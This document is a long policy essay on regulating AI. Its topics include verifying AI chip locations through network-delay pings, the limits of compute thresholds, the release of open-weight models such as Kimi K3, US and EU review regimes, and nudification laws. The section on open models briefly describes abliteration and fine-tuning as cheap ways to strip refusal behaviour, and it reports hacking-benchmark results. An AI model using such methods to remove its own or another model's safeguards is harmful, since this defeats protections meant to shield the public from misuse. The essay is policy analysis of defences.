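Sellers know where they sent a chip but not necessarily where it is a year later. Smugglers exploit this, and several proposals would make chips report their location. GPS is poorly suited to this because it works badly indoors and its signals can be faked. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the cost of faking a signal at as little as $200.

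IAPS prefers to locate chips by measuring network delay. Each chip holds a secret key. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh challenge, and the chip uses its key to compute a reply that no other chip could give. The landmark times the exchange. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so the delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark.

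IAPS illustrates this with real network timings. Suppose a Japanese company says its chip is in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A signal from Tokyo to Osaka takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the chip is at most 933 kilometres from Osaka and cannot be in China. If the company has secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds, and the limit becomes 4,848 kilometres. Much of China is within that distance, so the regulator has reason to investigate.

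A short delay is good evidence that a chip is not in China, but a long delay is weak evidence that it is, because congestion or an indirect cable route could have slowed the signal. Anyone trying to cheat can add delay, but that only makes the chip look more suspicious. Removing delay is harder because distance sets a minimum. Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so a signal between them would take 6.8 milliseconds even through a perfectly straight fibre, which is too long for a chip in Shanghai to appear to be in Tokyo.

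A determined state might send the signal by laser or radio instead, since light travels about 50% faster through air than through glass. IAPS suggests regulators could allow for this by assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. But at that speed a signal could cover almost 1,400 kilometres in 4.665 milliseconds, so regulators could no longer distinguish the chip that really is in Tokyo from one in Shanghai. A landmark in Tokyo would solve this, at some expense. An adversary could also hack the landmarks or try to extract the key from the chip. If the key were extracted, the timing would show the location of the key rather than the chip.

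IAPS thinks a few dozen landmarks would cover the world, and that the system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious, calling the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warning that the method's shortcomings have had too little attention. CSET still considers pings, combined with physical inspections to follow up leads, the best option available. That combination seems right, because an ambiguous ping is only a reason to investigate further.

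Knowing exactly where a chip is does not show who is using it or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in a Singapore server might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify. Pings help verify the location and customer checks help verify the user, but the use remains the hardest to verify.

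No US law yet requires exported chips to report their location. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require, as far as practicable, a mechanism on exported chips that can reveal illegal diversion. Commerce could accept periodic audits instead of location pings, but Rehman objects that a company expecting an inspector can move the evidence first. The bill also allows company attestations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), and these depend on the honesty of the firm under suspicion.

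*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach this bill and two others on chips to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it. The industry's position is unclear. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's staff privately told him that of course they could do it. NVIDIA has not confirmed this, and Foster has nothing in writing. IAPS finds that current chips already contain security modules that could probably handle the tracking after a software update, which supports Foster on the technical point.

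Privacy depends partly on who receives the data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. CSET would rather have a certified third party run the servers, because a chip maker that may lose sales by reporting its own customers has a conflict of interest.

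### How well compute tracks danger

The strongest evidence for using compute as a proxy comes from scaling laws. These are measured patterns in which a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers increase compute, data and parameters together. Particular abilities are less predictable and can appear suddenly, so compute is a better guide to a model's general strength than to whether it can help someone make a pathogen. Biden's order partly accounted for this by setting a limit of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general limit.

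A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that computing power per dollar doubles every two to two and a half years, so the price would halve in about that time and the rule would cover more and more ordinary firms. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so a model that deserved scrutiny at 10^25 FLOP may later be matched by one trained with 10^24, which the rule would not cover. Raising the threshold would exempt more ordinary firms, but it would also exempt more of these capable models.

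Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, barely registers in a count of this kind. The student from the first section adapts an image model in 15 minutes. In that time, a home graphics card doing 10^14 operations a second would perform about 10^17 operations, one hundred-millionth of the EU's threshold. Adding them to the original developer's total would barely change it, yet fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

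Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in a model that does this. The figures are illustrative, but OpenAI's o1-mini has already shown a shift in this direction. Ansari notes that the EU's threshold does not count inference compute. A service with millions of users still needs a data centre to supply that compute, but one user's share is tiny. Generating a token takes about 2 × *N* operations, so the invented model with 100 billion parameters could write a thousand attempts at a thousand-token answer using 2 × 10^17 FLOP, which would take about eight minutes on one H100 at the earlier rate.

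When training is spread over several sites, the total compute is still large but no single observer sees all of it. If the developer of the hypothetical 1.2 × 10^25 run divides it equally among five providers, each sees 2.4 × 10^24 and has no reason to report it. Someone has to add up the parts, which is possible only if all five report smaller jobs to the same office and the customer uses one identity. The new US rule partly does this by adding together "linked" data centres that work as a unified whole. The links may also help investigators, since sites that train a model jointly must exchange a lot of data.

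Critics differ on how useful compute thresholds remain. The sharpest criticism Ansari recounts comes from the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls them shortsighted. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always bring more risk. If she is right, changing the threshold cannot fix the rule. Pistillo and Villalobos, also in Ansari's account, focus on evasion. They list four ways to build a frontier model while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an already trained model, and using unusually large amounts of compute at inference.

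Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these points but answer that a threshold only decides which models deserve a closer look. Ansari, who wants new rules for inference, still finds it useful as a "pre-screen". On this view, the 10^25 FLOP threshold is easy to apply, the developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and evaluations of the finished model are then used to judge how dangerous it is.

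The reply is convincing for models above the compute threshold, because a closer review can clear the harmless ones. It is weaker for models below the threshold, which may never get that review. The AI Act allows for both errors by letting a developer argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and letting the European Commission designate a smaller model as risky. But developers have good reason to seek an exemption for a large model and little reason to report that a small one is dangerous. To find dangerous small models, the Commission needs information other than compute, such as tests of a sample of models below the threshold.

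## What can a rule reach when model weights are published?

A model that falls below every compute threshold still becomes visible when its developer publishes the weights. Developers want people to use their models, so they announce the release, and the weights appear on a hosting site with the company's name and a date. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the Chinese company's newest model on 23 October 2026 and promised the full weights by 4 November. Customers could already use the model on Moonshot's servers, so a government had up to twelve days to test it before the weights came out.

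Publishing model weights is among the easiest acts in the AI pipeline to detect and to tie to someone. A thief could publish stolen weights anonymously, and a developer who feared punishment could do the same with its own, but the developer would give up the customers and reputation that make a release worthwhile. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so a duty that applies only a week later may achieve very little.

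### What the developer gives up

The provider of a hosted model can log every request, correct the model overnight, refuse a customer or switch the model off. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models from the American developer Anthropic, on 12 June 2026, and the public lost access to them. This was possible because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. Moonshot published the weights of an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 27 July, according to Forkast. An order to withdraw K3 after that date might have made Moonshot delete its official copy, but the copies that others had downloaded would have kept working.

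A developer who finds a fault in a published model can release a better version but cannot make anyone switch to it, and people exploiting the fault have the most reason to keep the old one. Without usage logs, the developer may not even learn of the fault.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this behavior is stored in the weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that users of open models can often remove such safeguards easily. One technique, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edits the weights so the pattern no longer forms. Like fine-tuning, abliteration takes very little computing power.

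K3's users did not need such tricks for hacking. The British and American government institutes that test AI models examined K3 together, and The Decoder reports that K3's safeguards did not block work on exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. The institutes published their assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights, so both governments knew of the problem while only Moonshot held them.

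The developer still has a contract with its users. According to TechInformed, K3's licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model, but some businesses that sell access to it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot, and large commercial products must carry Moonshot's branding. These conditions do not apply to internal use. They cover businesses that are already visible to the public, but not a person running a private copy at home.

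### What a developer can do before release

Testing is the most obvious duty to place before publication. For an open model, the tester should measure what the model can do even if it currently refuses, since some users will remove the refusals. The institutes tested K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using 41 flaws found since 2023 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, while K3 scored 32 percent and the previous best open model 24 percent.

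Another possible duty is to publish documentation, such as an account of the training data and the test results. As an earlier section described, a firm can produce good documents without being safe. Publishing the weights makes some of the documentation easier to check, because any competent outsider can download the model and repeat the tests. Everyone can then examine the same file, whereas the developer of a hosted model can change it between the original test and a critic's.

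Moonshot tried a more demanding measure with K3.1 Pro, removing dangerous material from the training data. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that staff noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting security flaws during training. They traced the improvement to security material in the general data used midway through training, and to security exercises in the later reinforcement learning stage, where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. For the open release, they removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

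Moonshot then measured the effect of the removals on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model had chosen. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. K3 had solved 33.3 percent, and V4.1-Flash, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 85.7 percent (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

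Removing training data doubled K3's failures, from 9.5 to 19 in every hundred tasks. But the removals took back only about a sixth of the 57.2 points that further training had added to its score, probably because attacking software takes many of the same skills as repairing it, and Moonshot wanted to keep the model good at coding. Data removal may still last longer than a refusal, because someone who wants the lost ability back has to find suitable data and train the model again.

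Moonshot would have complied fully with a law requiring developers to remove hacking data, yet its model still broke into four programs out of five. Such a law would also be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't see the training data or the unreleased version of the model that shows what the removals achieved. A limit on the finished model's score on hacking tests would be easier to check. But a limit low enough to matter might force developers to publish models that are worse at ordinary programming, and somebody would have to keep choosing new tests as developers learned to make their models score badly on the old ones.

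Maier also reports that Moonshot set itself a different standard. The company does not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It adds that open access helps defenders, such as people checking old code that rarely gets a security review. The standard has no ceiling, because if closed models improve, the level of hacking ability that Moonshot considers acceptable for an open model rises with them.

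### How far open models lag behind

Moonshot's standard relies on a gap between open and closed models, and the size of that gap depends on the ability being measured. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, as Hedlin reports. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The gap in general ability is smaller. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

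By Raschka's figures, a rule that bound only American developers would hold back Ergo but leave everyone free to download K3.1 Pro, which is stronger, so it would hardly change what someone can do with a computer at home. A rule that somehow bound only Chinese developers would set the best open model back by about three months. What a rule can achieve depends largely on the most capable developer it doesn't cover, and a purely American rule would not currently cover the most capable developer of open models.

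The lag also gives defenders some time. If a closed model learns to find a certain kind of flaw, software maintainers may have about half a year to fix such flaws before an open model can find them. Tests of closed models are thus an early warning about open ones, provided someone passes the results to the maintainers and they act on them.

### The American review and its exemption

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* on 2 June 2026. It told officials to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary arrangement with developers. A developer can ask whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The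 order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences for developing, publishing or distributing models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* adds that participating developers keep control over the release date. But developers who stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*.

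The order does not mention open weights. Officials finished the detailed framework in August and kept it private, so outsiders know about it only from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models and says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. It does not clearly define what level of ability or security risk brings a model within its scope. During the review, the developer would store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

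There are reasons to exempt open models from the review, even though developers can withdraw closed models but not open ones. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy points out in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary arrangement would never have suited Chinese models such as K3. The American open models it might have reached are further behind. New dangers will usually appear first in closed models, which the review does cover. The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies on 4 August they were considering adding open models.

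Critics say the review is an undisclosed licensing system. The Center for American Progress bases this mainly on the timing of events. The government imposed the export controls on Anthropic ten days after an order that disclaimed licensing. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group, saying the government had asked it to. In July, officials reportedly gave it the "green light" for a full launch. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* likewise calls the result an arbitrary, after-the-fact system.

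These events all came before the framework existed, so they do not show how officials apply it, but they do show that refusing a request could have serious consequences for a company. The Center acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its stronger point is that secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing whether OpenAI agreed with the request or feared the treatment Anthropic had received. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that had no basis in statute. An informal request is harder to challenge because there is no refused permit to bring before a judge.

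Secrecy also affects the developers whom the framework exempts. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), officials largely left open-source developers, among others, out of the preview. These developers cannot read the wording of their exemption, and officials may withdraw it. The text was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not establish, among other things, which models it covers.

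### Europe's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is a public law with compulsory duties. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A developer who releases the model as open source is exempt from the first two duties but must still meet the other two. To qualify, it must publish the weights with information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for certain uses, so K3's licence would probably not qualify.

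The exemption does not apply to models the Act treats as a systemic risk, mainly those above its compute threshold. Their developers must also test them, reduce any risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act thus places most of its duties on developers of the open models most likely to be dangerous, and the American framework leaves those models out. The Act also applies to foreign developers who offer a model in the EU, although collecting a fine from a company with no European office may be difficult.

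Testing before release works equally well for open and closed models, but some of the other duties fit open weights poorly. A developer without usage logs will learn of few incidents to report, and protecting weights from theft achieves nothing once they are published. The Commission may also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, which could end the use of a hosted model but would mostly stop new downloads of an open one from the official page.

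### Are weights speech?

A compulsory American licence for publishing weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require permission before someone may speak. In the 1990s a federal district court held that the source code of an encryption program was speech (a later section describes the case). Source code is written for people to read as well as for machines to run, but even an expert cannot read a model's billions of weights in the same way.

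Commentators in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, disagree about how much this difference matters. One essay discusses the encryption case and argues against a general right to distribute weights. Another replies that language models are made from human expression and have a claim to be "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. The second essay's author concedes that this is contestable. A third essay, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, takes a position in between. It argues that a chatbot may express an opinion that nobody at its developer holds, so its answers are not well understood as one person's message to another. It still accepts that some laws about models and weights could be unconstitutional.

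The argument about chatbots' answers does not quite settle the question of release, because a person or company does decide to publish a file, and researchers learn from studying it. Much probably depends on the reason for the restriction. Most people would consider it censorship to refuse a licence because of a model's political answers. A refusal based on the model's ability to break into the Linux kernel targets what the file does when someone runs it, and seems easier to defend.

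Vagle suggests that lawmakers build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme, whichever view turns out to be right. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, offers a model. The Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, to go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film, and to bear the burden of proof there. A review of weights on those terms would need a short deadline and evidence that a judge could examine. A secret standard and a classified test would make both requirements harder to enforce. A duty to test a model and publish the results would carry less constitutional risk than a licence, since the developer could still publish the weights whatever the tests found, although forcing people to publish information can raise its own speech questions.

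### The case for release and the case for duties

Open release has wide support in the industry. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) posted compares open weights with open-source software, which lowered costs and gave American engineers a shared foundation. The letter says open models would widen access, encourage competition and give people more control over the technology they use. ComplexDiscovery counted 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google, which joined late. Anthropic, which has published no open models, did not sign. Companies on both sides have commercial interests, since NVIDIA, which organised the letter, sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

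The best answer is that most of these benefits come from having the models, which a developer can still release after testing. A month's delay would do fairly little harm to a company that wants cheaper software. That answer is weaker if the developer can fail the test. Mike Masnick complains in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that Anthropic opposes a ban but would forbid everything that makes open models good. Moonshot's experience gives this complaint some support. Removing the obvious hacking data left most of the ability in place, and a stricter standard could well have made the model less useful to programmers.

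The case for imposing duties at release is that nobody can recall a published file, so mistakes are permanent. Release is also about the only moment when one visible company can act on behalf of everyone whom private misuse might later harm.

Opponents reply that the duty would fall on the wrong developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models largely overlap. If American rules delayed or weakened American open models, more users would choose Chinese ones. Hedlin would rather have the United States make safer open models a national priority. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) adds that the government's complaints about Chinese developers concerned fraudulent access to hosted models and smuggled chips, not open weights. Officials can pursue those offences without restricting publication, but that would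 not stop a developer who had broken no law from publishing a dangerous model.

The reply about foreign competitors is a strong argument against a power to forbid release, which would deprive a country of its own open models and bring little safety unless other countries did the same. It is a weaker argument against a duty to test models and publish the results, which is much less burdensome and gives defenders useful information even if no other country follows. Washington could also target the sites and cloud services that offer Chinese models, as the next section discusses. And Beijing may impose limits of its own. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), the Chinese government was apparently weighing export restrictions on the country's AI technology, including open-weight models, in July 2026. Moonshot still published K3's weights that month and promised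 K3.1 Pro's in October.

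## What can hosting sites, networks and payment firms see?

After a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies store the file, carry it to users and handle any payments, and these companies see different things.

| Intermediary | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model-sharing site | The file, its name, tags and description, the uploader's account, the number of downloads | What people do with their copies |
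| Network operator | The addresses at each end and the amount of data | The content, if encrypted |
| Social platform | Posts and the accounts behind them | How the poster made a picture |
| App store | The app, its developer and its advertising | What each user does with the app |
| Payment firm | The seller, its declared line of business, the size of each payment, disputed charges | The model or picture that the money paid for |

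Network operators see the least, because encryption hides even which file a customer has downloaded. A later section covers laws that make internet providers responsible for what their customers do or require them to block websites, which were developed mostly to deal with copyright. Some messaging services also encrypt pictures so that the platform can't see them, and the section on encryption discusses proposals to scan such messages. Payment firms would know nothing about the student who made a fake picture of a classmate, because the model was free.

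### Files that are also tools

Model-sharing sites see the most, but what they see is hard to judge. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) explains that a model is both content, because it can reproduce some of its training material, and a tool, whose effects depend on what later users do with it.

Their main example is GPT-4chan. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful 4chan board. He let the model post there more than 30,000 times, described the stunt in a video and uploaded the model to Hugging Face. Nobody had to investigate what the model was, but Hugging Face had no policy for such a case. Three days after the upload its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the model but offered to keep it online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the feature that let visitors try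 it on the site. Staff eventually blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers could have used this one to study how to detect hateful posts.

Hosting sites have tried licences that forbid certain uses, gates that require users to request access, and automated scanning. Gorwa and Veale consider these measures important but limited. A licence does little to restrain someone running a private copy, but a gate at least gives the site a record of who requested the model.

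Labels can help too, though uploaders write them. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploaders on Civitai had tagged almost 5,000 "celebrity" models as "sexy" but only 77 as "nude". They suspect that some uploaders disguise a model's purpose to stay within the site's terms. At the time, those terms banned sexual depictions of real people on the site but did not expressly ban models that could produce them, so an uploader who chose modest sample pictures broke no clear rule. The name of the person depicted is harder to disguise, because other users need it to find the model.

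A small group also did most of the uploading. About half of the 2,804 people who had shared such a model had shared only one. The other half had uploaded 96 percent of the models, including one person who had uploaded 975. Civitai could therefore have dealt with nearly all of the models by acting on about 1,400 accounts, although banned users can open new ones. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning repeat uploaders and asking for evidence that the person depicted consented. Civitai had enforced a stricter rule for content involving children. The researchers found no models designed to make photorealistic pictures of children, and the site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images.

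### Why sellers fear losing their bank

Payment firms know much less about a model than its host does, but they can do a seller more damage. The best evidence comes from spam email. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) built on a study that the same group had published a year earlier, in which they followed links in spam messages, bought medicines, software and fake luxury goods from the sites, and recorded which companies each sale depended on. More than 95 percent of the spam advertised sites whose payments were handled by three banks.

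In a card payment, the buyer's bank sends money through a network such as Visa to the seller's bank. If the seller disappears, the seller's bank must cover refunds, so it commonly holds back 10 percent of a risky seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. If a hypothetical seller took $500,000 a month, the bank would hold about $300,000 at any time under the longer period. A seller can replace a web address in minutes for a few dollars, but a seller who loses its bank may also lose the held money and then spend weeks finding another bank that will accept it.

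By 2012, brand owners were making undercover purchases and sending the evidence to the card networks, which traced the seller's bank and threatened it with fines. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales programmes over two years. A focused campaign by brand owners devastated the card-funded trade in counterfeit software. Less careful campaigns against online pharmacies closed some programmes and pushed others towards riskier ways of taking payment, but many survived. The researchers think care and persistence explain the different results, but the comparison doesn't prove this because the two trades also differ in other ways.

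The method works only if a sale passes through a card network, and it works much better if an undercover purchase is enough to prove the offence. An app that charges users to digitally undress people in photographs meets both conditions. The method can't be used against a free model on a hosting site, because nothing is sold.

### Civitai loses its card payments

Civitai was between the two. People could download models for free, but the site sold memberships and a currency called Buzz for generating images. In 2025 it came under pressure from payment firms. It first banned depictions of self-harm, incest and several fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped people earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

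This did not save Civitai's account, and the site had to stop taking cards on 23 May, as 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The same month, Civitai banned all models of real people. It blamed new laws as well as payment firms, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, so the ban can't be attributed to payment firms alone. A rival site, Tensor.Art, then restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure.

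404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organised effort to save the banned models, in which users downloaded them from Civitai and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. That is roughly one for every seven that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai at the end of 2024, though the counts come from different dates. The ban probably made such models harder for a casual user to find, but many remained available.

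The uploaders may have moved so easily because they had little income to lose. Hawkins and colleagues estimate that users had tipped the makers of Civitai's celebrity models about $1,500 in total, for models with almost 15 million downloads. Payment firms could threaten the site's income, but they had little influence over people who were willing to share the files for free.

### Could the law ban a dangerous open model?

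The same question arises on a larger scale with the most capable open models, which the American review leaves out. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes reviewing them like any other models and banning those that fail, but calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea".

The usual objection to a ban, which MacCarthy quotes from the AI reporter Tony Peng, is that published weights are "shared globally in minutes". A ban would then stop law-abiding American companies and researchers while criminals abroad downloaded the model anyway. MacCarthy answers that people still have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run the model on servers owned by a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. Other copies would go underground, where ordinary companies would not look for them.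 Governments ban guns and child abuse images for the same reason, even though some offenders keep them.

A ban's reach depends partly on the size of the model. A hypothetical language model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so holding the whole model in the chips' memory would take at least 13 of them. Few people own even one, so most users of such a model would have to rent the chips. The student's image model ran on a home graphics card, so it needed no cloud service.

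Even for large models, though, MacCarthy's argument works better against companies that offer a banned model than against customers who bring their own copy. Amazon can remove a model from its catalogue, but it can't easily tell whether a customer who rents plain chips has loaded the same model, because it would have to look through the customer's files. A hosting site can compare each upload with a digital fingerprint of the banned file, but an exact fingerprint stops matching if a single weight is changed. The site would then have to rely on the uploader's description, or run the model and test it.

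Banning a model after publication would be most effective against harms that grow with the number of users. If fewer people can find a model that writes convincing scam messages, there will probably be fewer scams. A ban would do much less to prevent an attack that needs only one skilled group with one copy. The worst dangers people fear from open models are of this kind, so a ban seems a poor substitute for testing before publication. A ban would still give developers a reason to take the tests seriously, because a model that failed would lose its American customers.

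MacCarthy concedes that foreign hosts and users are the real gap, and would fill it by cooperating with China on narrow technical risks. Sharma (2026) is more doubtful. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* argues that a government can't embargo weights as it can telecoms equipment, and that a true ban on downloads may be unlawful. Every restriction on Chinese models that Congress had enacted by September 2026 applied to the government's own purchases. Sharma also mentions reports that the administration was considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would use MacCarthy's control point but select models by country of origin, so it would remove harmless Chinese models from American sites while leaving dangerous American ones available.

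### Labels and watermarks

Other duties apply to what a model produces. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide image, audio, video or text generators to mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Those who use such systems to make deepfakes must usually disclose that the content is artificial. These duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In June the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code with practical steps. The law firm Jones Day expects the code to become a reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

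A mark can be a note in the file's metadata, which is easy to read but disappears when someone takes a screenshot. It can also be a watermark, a faint pattern in the picture itself that a detector can find. Watermarks can survive some copying and compression, though heavy editing may destroy them. A platform can check millions of uploads for either kind of mark automatically, which makes marking one of the easiest ways to observe AI-made content.

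But the tool has to add the mark, and someone who runs an open model at home can often switch the marking off, so a missing mark doesn't show that a picture is real. Marks are most useful when honest people make a picture with a mainstream product and others later pass it on without explanation. They do little for the classmate in the fake nude picture, because it humiliates them even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake.

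### Removal within 48 hours

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to act when a victim complains. Since 19 May 2026, covered platforms must offer a way to request the removal of intimate pictures posted without the subject's consent. They have 48 hours from a valid request to remove the picture and any identical copies they know of. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, enforces these duties, and its chairman wrote to Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and other large platforms shortly before they took effect, according to the FTC (2026).

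If a platform misses the removal deadline, the victim can report it at a dedicated government website, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. The regulator can then easily identify a breach without a search, by checking the date of the request and whether the picture is still up. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per offence.

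The duty covers only "identical" copies. A platform can find these by comparing fingerprints, but cropping the picture makes a different file. Other software can recognise near-copies, though it makes more mistakes, and the Act doesn't require platforms to use it. A victim may therefore have to find the altered copies and complain again.

### Duties on suppliers of nudify tools

"Nudify" tools turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. On 20 May 2026 the FTC sent warnings to twelve websites that supply these tools. In its template letter, the FTC accuses each site of failing to meet the Act's requirements for removing pictures, although ABA Journal describes the letters as warnings to stop offering the tools. Under this Act alone, a site might be able to comply by adding a working removal form and continue selling its service.

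Minnesota's law goes further by penalising the supplier of the tool. The state can impose fines of $500,000 per violation, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce antinudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). The law took effect on 1 August 2026, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to stop it. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) cites an estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days after an editing feature launched, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Grok made all of these images through a hosted service that could check each request.

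Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's nudification law on 4 September, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. He didn't decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, and xAI appealed the same day. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by then xAI said it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota. A duty on a hosted supplier had changed the product within weeks. The change applied only to users Grok could locate in Minnesota, and it didn't affect open models run on home computers.

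The EU has also had a ban since 2 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, providers may not put a system on the EU market if it makes intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, and lacks adequate technical safeguards. The ban also covers deployers who use a system for this purpose. Orrick notes that it extends beyond systems designed to make such pictures, so it can cover a general image generator like Grok. The ban is too new to have an enforcement record. Open models will probably be the hardest cases, because users can remove a safeguard that was adequate at release.

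App stores could help enforce such bans. A reviewer can upload a consenting colleague's photograph and see what the app does with it, which is a much better test than reading the app's description. But a supplier that the store rejects can still operate from a website, as the twelve suppliers that the FTC warned were already doing.

### What lawful users lose

Intermediaries often can't tell lawful uses from unlawful ones, and they usually lose more by allowing an unlawful use than by blocking a lawful one. Suppose a platform receives a request to remove a picture and thinks the request has only a 2 percent chance of being valid. If refusing a valid request brings the maximum fine, refusing this one costs $1,062 on average. Keeping the picture online earns the platform almost nothing, so it will probably remove it.

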